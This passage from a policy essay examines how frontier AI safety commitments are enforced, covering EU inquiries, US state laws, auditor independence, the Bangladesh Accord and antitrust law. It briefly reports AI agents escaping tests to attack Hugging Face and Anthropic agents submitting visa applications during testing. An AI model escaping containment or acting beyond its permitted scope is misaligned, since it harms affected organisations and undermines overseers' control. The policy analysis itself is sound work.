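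Consumers have slightly better prospects. The AI Act is on the list of EU laws that approved consumer organisations can enforce in court on consumers' behalf. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must also apply new product liability rules that treat software as a product and don't require an injured person to prove carelessness. If the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, a court will presume it was defective. A patient hurt in the second version of the example could use these rules, but the hospital could not, because they compensate only individuals.

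### The Commission's questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

The break-ins by AI agents were the first test. On 9 October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital technology, convened the independent scientists who advise the AI Office. The Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security, external evaluations and monitoring, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reported that each company received two requests and that the Commission had the answers on 24 November. The Commission also wants to know how many incidents there were and whether any affected European organisations.

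Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, though it might wait until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission has imposed no penalty.

The companies have a serious defence, because the AI Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model escaped the test and affected the EU market, as the official thought had happened with Hugging Face. The Act doesn't state this rule explicitly, so the companies may well challenge it in court.

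The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell models in Europe, so they have to manage such risks. According to Engadget, the agents that attacked Hugging Face used GPT-5.6 as well as a more capable unreleased model. If GPT-5.6 was already on sale, the exemption for models not yet on the market would not cover it.

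OpenAI could also point out that the attack happened in July, before the Commission could fine anyone. The Commission would probably have to base a fine on a failure that continued after 2 August, such as an inadequate risk assessment that OpenAI had not corrected.

### Should private people be able to sue?

California, New York and the EU all rely mainly on public bodies to enforce their frontier AI rules. One reason is that a single agency can interpret the rules consistently, while hundreds of private suits could produce conflicting interpretations. Another is that the state can read confidential incident reports, but a campaign group would have to sue without them or persuade a judge to release details that might help hackers.

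The best reason to leave enforcement of these laws to a regulator is that companies write their own frameworks, so they can respond to the threat of lawsuits by promising less. If any user could sue over any departure, lawyers would remove every number and date, and the frameworks would read like the Accord. Public enforcement creates the same temptation, but a regulator can choose to overlook trivial departures.

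The argument for private suits is that public bodies may not act. Ten months after the Midas Project's accusation, the public still did not know whether anyone had investigated it. Expertise is also scarce. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) noted that Bonta was planning to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" less than two months before SB 53 took effect. California also has a financial stake in the companies it polices. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this investment helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, but another attorney general might be less willing.

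Two American laws on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, give some idea of the difference. Illinois passed one in 2008 that lets individuals sue for $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. Facebook users sued under it in 2015 over the company's face-recognition feature, and Facebook settled for $650 million in 2021. In 2023 the state's highest court held that every scan of a worker's finger could be a separate violation. The restaurant chain White Castle estimated that this could cost it more than $17 billion, and legislators limited the law in 2024.

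Texas has a similar law, dating from 2009, that only its attorney general can enforce. He first sued under it in 2022, also against Facebook's parent company, Meta, and won a $1.4 billion settlement. That was more than the Illinois case produced, but private claimants in Illinois had sued seven years earlier. Private lawsuits also exposed companies to penalties far out of proportion to the harm.

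A frontier AI law could avoid the worst of both by letting private groups sue for an order to follow the framework, but not for money beyond their legal costs. It could also require them to notify the attorney general first, much as environmental laws require notice before citizen suits. In the missed-audit example, a group could ask the court to order the missing assessment, which is what most people objecting to the release would want. Companies would still have some reason to write vaguer frameworks, so the law would also need to set minimum requirements for them, like Illinois's annual audit.

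### Federal efforts to override state laws

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill. Thirty-six attorneys general from both parties objected, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*). Congress left the provision out.

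President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The order can't cancel SB 53 by itself. A president can tell the Justice Department to sue, but a court would strike down the law only if it conflicted with the Constitution, a federal statute or a regulation that Congress had authorised.

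The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, has also considered whether it could preempt state AI laws. In December 2025 Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed the idea. A telecommunications regulator seems unlikely to get power over AI developers' safety frameworks without a new law from Congress.

The government could argue, with some truth, that California is in effect regulating the whole country. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) called the three state laws a de facto national standard, because companies release the same models everywhere. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, although most of the affected farms were in other states. A claim that SB 53 violates the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak might be more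 likely to succeed, since most of the law requires them to publish information.

SB 53 has exceptions for cases where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A company with a large defence contract might one day rely on the second exception.

If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, the frameworks would become voluntary again. The Federal Trade Commission could still pursue companies that misdescribed their frameworks, but no one could act against companies that openly abandoned them. A federal law that made frameworks binding nationwide would be simpler than three state laws, and OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, says he wants mandatory national safety standards. The Next Web noted in August that Congress was deadlocked. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, pointed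 out that some companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

### The Super Intelligence Force's demand for incident reports

The administration has also begun to make demands. The Super Intelligence Force, headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Axios that reporting and fixing AI incidents is a national security duty, not a voluntary step. But as reported in UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the statement included no way to check compliance and no penalty.

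Clayton had in mind a recent incident in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. He said officials had immediately told Anthropic to help those affected and prevent it from happening again. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he said the public wanted to know the government was "requiring" frontier companies to address harms. According to the same report, the Force was still considering mandatory reporting. The article also presented his approach as building on the Accord, whose commitments he thought the government must turn into action.

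The reports cite no statute for the demand, and a task force can't create a legal duty by announcing one. An earlier administration relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president certain controls over the economy. Under that law, the Commerce Department began requiring some developers to report safety test results in January 2024, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). Trump revoked the order behind that requirement on his first day back in office.

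Companies may comply with the Force anyway, because the government buys their products and one of the Force's leaders chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which is already investigating two of the companies. But a company would not be breaking any federal law just by keeping quiet about an incident.

The Force has until about 1 February 2027 to send Trump its recommendations, and SB 53 could give them legal effect. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow that document instead of California's reporting rules, but failing to meet its standards violates SB 53. If the Force issued strict enough guidelines, even voluntary ones, a company that chose to follow them under SB 53 could owe California up to $1 million for each incident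 it failed to report.

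## Auditors, arbitrators and rival signatories as enforcers

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. Companies that make a pledge together can name their own enforcer and agree on its powers without waiting for a legislature. The Accord's signatories didn't name one, and the closest they came was the outside assessment in the third layer.

### Who picks the auditor

Each company picks and pays its own auditor. According to Mondaq's commentary, the government neither selects nor approves the auditors, and the board committee has no instructions on what to do if an auditor reports a serious problem. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, favors letting companies choose because it thinks this avoids the usual faults of government licensing.

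The drawback is that the company being assessed sets the terms. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, five business days with its Astra model before release. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and ended up with four days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

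Independent evaluators are also hard to find. Anthropic has arranged for evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture to work inside the company, but Accenture also has a business promoting Anthropic's tools to other firms. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the best-known nonprofit evaluator, takes no payment from AI companies, but it uses their models for free and has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff have close friends or relatives at the companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports complaints about some evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a charitable movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk.

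Accountants had a similar problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors of listed companies from selling those companies most kinds of consulting, and put a committee of each company's independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor. The Accord's fourth layer has a similar committee, but no rule prevents a signatory from hiring an auditor that also sells its products.

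### What evaluators may see and publish

METR's early work shows how much an auditor's role depends on its contract. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude before their release, and people described this work as an audit. METR disagreed, saying in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs.

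METR's access has since improved a great deal. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, it saw internal documents, got written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of a later report. Four companies also let METR test their internal models and read the models' written reasoning, though each company had approval over which non-public evidence METR published.

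On 15 October 2026 Anthropic went further by giving six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings but can insist on narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing the redacted material.

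Few evaluators have such terms. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest, which currently includes SecureBio, need its approval to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect trade secrets. The concern about trade secrets is legitimate, because details that matter for judging a model's risks can also be valuable to competitors.

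Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the inspectors regulators station inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because a bank can't choose its inspectors or send them home, and their agency can order it to change its practices. Anthropic chose METR and could presumably choose not to renew the arrangement.

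### Why an auditor rarely has a claim of its own

An auditor may be the first outsider to learn that a company has broken a pledge, but can do little about it in court because the company didn't make the pledge to the auditor. The auditor has a separate contract with the company, typically covering access, confidentiality and perhaps a fee. The company can ignore a serious fault in its controls without breaching that contract.

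The auditor's main power is to refuse to approve the controls, to resign, and to explain why in public if its contract allows. Financial auditors have stronger powers. Since 1995 a federal law has required the auditor of a listed company to tell the board if management fails to deal with a serious illegal act. The company then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission. If it doesn't, the auditor must resign or send the Commission its own report, and private parties can't sue the auditor over the report's contents. Federal law has no equivalent for AI evaluators.

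Even these powers are useless in the missed-audit example, because the company never hired an evaluator. Without being hired, an evaluator has no access, no findings and no contract to enforce. If the company had hired one and then cancelled, the evaluator could claim its fee, but nobody could force it to demand that the audit go ahead.

Evaluators may be more useful as witnesses than as enforcers. A confidentiality agreement doesn't normally excuse anyone from answering a government subpoena, so an agency could get information that an evaluator's contract stops it from publishing. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the FTC was investigating the evaluator METR as well as the AI companies, and was expected to demand information. METR's notes might show what a company knew about its own controls, which marketing materials can't. But if the FTC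 treats METR as a suspect, other evaluators may decide it is safer not to look closely.

A company could also use an audit in its own defence. The Cato Institute asked whether passing an audit would mean the government won't sue, and the signatories left that question open. A favourable report would be evidence that the company took care, but a court would want to know how long the auditor had and what it could see.

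### The Bangladesh Accord

The best model for an enforceable joint safety pledge comes from the clothing industry. On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditing firms had visited factories in the building for Western brands, but their job did not include checking whether the building was sound.

Within three weeks, clothing companies began to sign the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 eventually joined, including H&M, Inditex and Primark. The other parties were two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and several Bangladeshi unions. Four labour-rights groups signed as witnesses. Companies and unions had equal numbers on the steering committee, and the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, provided a neutral chair.

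The companies promised to do specific things over five years:

- pay for inspections by independent safety experts, with each company contributing up to $500,000 a year according to how much it bought from Bangladesh;
- require their suppliers to carry out the repairs that the inspectors ordered;
- agree prices and other terms that let the suppliers afford the repairs;
- stop buying from any factory that refused.

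The inspectors published their reports factory by factory. By 2018 the programme covered more than 1,600 factories, and their owners had fixed about 85% of the hazards that the first inspections found.

Any signatory with a complaint against another could take it to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide. Either side could then appeal to arbitrators, whose decision would be final. The companies agreed that courts in their home countries could enforce the arbitrators' award under the New York Convention, a treaty by which most countries recognise arbitration awards made abroad.

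Several large American companies stayed out, and the arbitration clause was a main reason. Gap said it would sign if the only sanction for a breach were public expulsion. Gap, Walmart and others instead set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which also inspected factories but gave unions no right to take a brand to arbitration.

### Two cases in The Hague

In 2016 IndustriALL and UNI brought two arbitrations against global fashion brands, alleging that each brand had failed to make its suppliers finish repairs on time and had not agreed terms that made the repairs affordable. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, which supports tribunals but has no permanent bench of judges, administered both cases.

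The brands first tried to stop the cases by arguing that the steering committee had never properly decided the disputes, so there was no decision to appeal. In September 2017 the arbitrators rejected this objection and let the cases continue. If they had accepted it, the company members of the committee could have blocked any claim by refusing to vote for a decision.

The arbitrators also had to decide how much the public could know, since the unions wanted openness and the brands wanted privacy. They allowed the cases' existence and basic details to be published but kept the brands' names secret.

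The first brand settled in December 2017 on confidential terms, and the second settled in January 2018 for $2.3 million. Of that, $2 million went towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund that the union federations ran for supply chain workers. The arbitrators closed both cases in July 2018, after the brands carried out the settlements. They never ruled on whether the brands had broken their promises, so they left no interpretation of the main duties for later cases.

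The sums were small for global brands, and the cases took well over a year. But the unions got money for the repairs they had asked for, without having to show that a factory had burned down or that they had lost anything themselves.

A second agreement replaced the first in 2018. In June 2020 a Bangladeshi body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the inspections. Its board included factory owners, brands and unions, and unions worried about losing leverage over the brands. In 2021 brands and unions signed the International Accord, which kept binding arbitration and allowed for expansion to other countries. A version for Pakistan followed, and a new international agreement began in November 2023 for three years, with an option to renew for three more.

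### Why the unions could sue

Unlike the workers who sued Walmart in California, who had no promise to enforce, the unions had signed the Bangladesh agreement. The brands had therefore made their promises to the unions, and nobody had to decide whether the unions were intended beneficiaries.

In Bangladesh the brands also accepted obligations of their own, so a brand could be in breach even when its supplier had failed to install the fire doors. Under many supplier codes, by contrast, the factory promises decent conditions and the brand reserves the right to check.

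The parties had consented to arbitration, and arbitrators take their authority from the agreement, so the unions did not need to show the personal injury that an American federal court requires. The published inspection reports also gave the unions evidence of which repairs were late.

The inspectors only had to find the faults. The unions, which had members in the industry and did not depend on the brands for access, decided whether to bring a claim. This division of roles suits AI quite well, because an evaluator that also sued the companies it assessed would find it hard to get access to them again.

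Individual workers still had no right to arbitrate and depended on a union choosing to act for them. The agreement also owed a lot to its timing, because brands signed while newspapers were printing photographs of their labels in the rubble.

### Agreements that a government can enforce

The US government has its own model, the security agreements of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which allow a foreign takeover on conditions such as keeping sensitive data in the US or letting only US citizens run certain systems.

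An agreement can require the company to pay an outside monitor or auditor who checks that it meets the conditions and reports to the government. The committee can insist on approving the choice of monitor or auditor. The company may also have to appoint a security officer and let officials inspect its premises.

The maximum penalty for breaching an agreement made since late December 2024 is the greatest of $5 million, the value of the transaction and the value of the company's interest in the American business. An agreement can also fix the damages for a breach in advance. In 2024 the committee disclosed a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile, which had failed to prevent unauthorised access to some sensitive data after its merger with Sprint and had been slow to report it. After a serious breach, the committee can reopen its review of the deal.

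The former CFIUS negotiator wrote in Homeland Security News Wire that the White House Accord had promising ideas but left the companies' commercial incentives unchanged. The main difficulty with copying CFIUS's approach is that companies sign its agreements because the president can block their deals, whereas no AI company needs the president's permission to release a model. The government would have to find leverage elsewhere, perhaps in its own purchases of AI or in a new law.

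The Cato Institute pointed out that the Accord sets no limits on how the government might punish a company that falls short, and worried that officials could use export controls or other tools with little need to justify themselves. A fixed penalty in the agreement would protect both the companies and the public.

### Clauses an AI pledge would need

A revised pledge could borrow from both models and still fit on one page. It would need five clauses:

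1. **An enforcer.** A named independent body may bring a claim against any signatory, without having to show a loss.
2. **Evidence.** Before releasing a frontier model, each company publishes the auditor's name, the dates of the assessment and its scope. The enforcer may read the full report and question the staff responsible.
3. **A fixed remedy.** A company that releases a model without the assessment must get one within 30 days and pay a stated sum.
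4. **A forum.** Arbitrators decide disputes and publish their decisions, with the company's name.
5. **Waiver.** Only the enforcer may excuse a breach, and it must publish its reasons. A company that wants to leave must give a year's notice.

The enforcer is the hardest to choose, because AI has no obvious equivalent of the garment unions. The people at risk from a model that attacks hospitals mostly have no connection to the company or to one another. A consumer group with technical staff could do the job, and so could a new body with members from hospitals, banks and other organisations that hackers attack. Either should have its own money, because if the signatories could cut its budget each year, it would be in much the same position as an evaluator that wants to be invited back.

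The size of the payment depends on what a company gains by cheating and how likely it is that somebody notices. If *G* is the gain and *p* the probability of detection, the payment *F* deters the breach only if

*p* × *F* > *G*

Suppose skipping an audit saves a company $4 million and lets it launch early, which brings in another $20 million. If the breach has a 60% chance of coming to light, the penalty has to exceed $40 million to make skipping the audit unprofitable on average. If the company must publish the auditor's name before every release, a missing audit is almost certain to be noticed, and a penalty a little over $24 million is enough. Good evidence requirements therefore allow a smaller penalty, which companies might be more willing to accept.

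For an American court, the contract should explain what harm the payment reflects, such as the cost of a late assessment and of warning users, so that it doesn't look like a punishment. English courts have been more flexible since 2015, when the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge against Barry Beavis, who had stayed 56 minutes too long in a free car park. The operator had lost nothing measurable, but it had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces free, and the charge wasn't out of proportion to that interest. Companies that signed a safety pledge under English law could similarly argue that they have a legitimate interest in public trust.

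The waiver clause prevents one friendly signatory from releasing a rival on behalf of everyone, which a joint right in American law might allow. The notice period prevents a company from withdrawing one day and releasing its unaudited model the next. The drafters would still have to replace "should" with "will" for the arbitrators to have anything to enforce.

In the missed-audit example, this pledge would result in an audit and a payment even if no model had harmed anyone. The hospital in the second version would still have to sue to recover its own repair costs.

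### Can rivals police one another?

President Trump has suggested that the companies will police each other. They are well placed to do so because they hire from one another, test one another's models and lose sales when a competitor cuts corners on safety. But American antitrust law limits what rivals can agree to and how they can punish one another.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices, without looking at the reasons for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Someone who loses money because of an illegal agreement can claim three times the loss.

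Private enforcement can break antitrust law. In the 1930s, a group of American dress designers agreed not to sell to shops that stocked cheap copies of their designs. Their association sent shoppers to look for copies, held trials of accused retailers and fined members who broke the rules. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court held the scheme illegal, partly because the guild acted as a private government for the industry.

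Nvidia has the strongest means of punishing other signatories, because it sells many of the chips on which AI developers train their models. If the signatories agreed that Nvidia would stop supplying any company that skipped its audit, this would closely resemble the guild's boycott. The brands in Bangladesh also agreed to stop buying from certain factories, but independent inspectors decided which repairs were necessary, and each brand negotiated its own prices. An AI pledge with an independent enforcer would be legally safer for similar reasons, and safer still if penalties funded safety research instead of going to competitors.

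A safety motive doesn't necessarily protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for public safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

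Car makers offer a closer warning about joint safety promises. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American manufacturers of using an agreement to cooperate on pollution controls to delay those controls, by promising one another not to install new equipment before an agreed date. The companies settled without admitting the charge.

### The exemption the companies wanted

This became a practical issue in September 2026, when Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together. He wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, quickly expressed support. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown.

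Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business on 18 September, before the Accord existed. They argue that the public statements amounted to an agreement and that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They accept that any company may slow down by itself and object only to the companies agreeing to do it (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). One plaintiff, Cheyenne Hunt, complained that the companies wrote the deal, enforce it and can rewrite it, according to ANI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google face federal antitrust lawsuit*.

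Supporting a rival's essay on social media is weak evidence of an agreement, particularly when the essay asks the government to help. The subscribers must also show that they lost something. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a case in which consumers said that Google's search deals had held back innovation. A federal judge ruled against them because they had no evidence that a better search engine would otherwise have existed. The subscribers could find it just as hard to prove what an AI model would have been like without a slowdown.

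FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, opposed an antitrust exemption. He argued that companies asking for both new regulations and an exemption are asking for protection from new competitors, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made much the same complaint. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

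Others think the companies don't need an antitrust waiver. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for weeks and saw no need for one. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that the law doesn't prohibit genuine work on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points to a 2014 statement in which the department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information on cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Warnings about a flaw in a model are similar, but discussions of release dates, training budgets or the pace of development are much riskier.

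Most of the antitrust experts questioned in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected a formal antitrust exemption but wanted official guidance. One worried that regulators who weighed safety against lost competition would be doing what the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably forbids, and would soon have to weigh every other social goal too.

That objection is much stronger against a slowdown than against audits. The signatories can defend audits as good for competition, since customers buy with more confidence when they can trust and compare products. An audit pledge also leaves each company free to choose when to launch, as long as it does the checks. The Accord's own commitments therefore probably need no exemption. An agreement to delay new models probably does, and only Congress could grant one that binds private plaintiffs. If Congress were willing to do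 that, it could also order the delay itself and leave enforcement to a regulator.

Guidance from the government would give companies less protection, because it binds neither the courts nor people who sue. But it could persuade a judge, and it would be easy to request. A company can describe a planned arrangement to the Justice Department, which states in a public letter whether it intends to challenge the plan. In 2014 the department told CyberPoint, a firm that wanted to run a platform for sharing information about cyber threats, that it did not intend to challenge its plan. Stanley Woodward, who now oversees the antitrust division, has said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". The six signatories could bring him a draft agreement with an enforcer, a fixed payment and a ban on discussing launch dates, and ask whether he would object.
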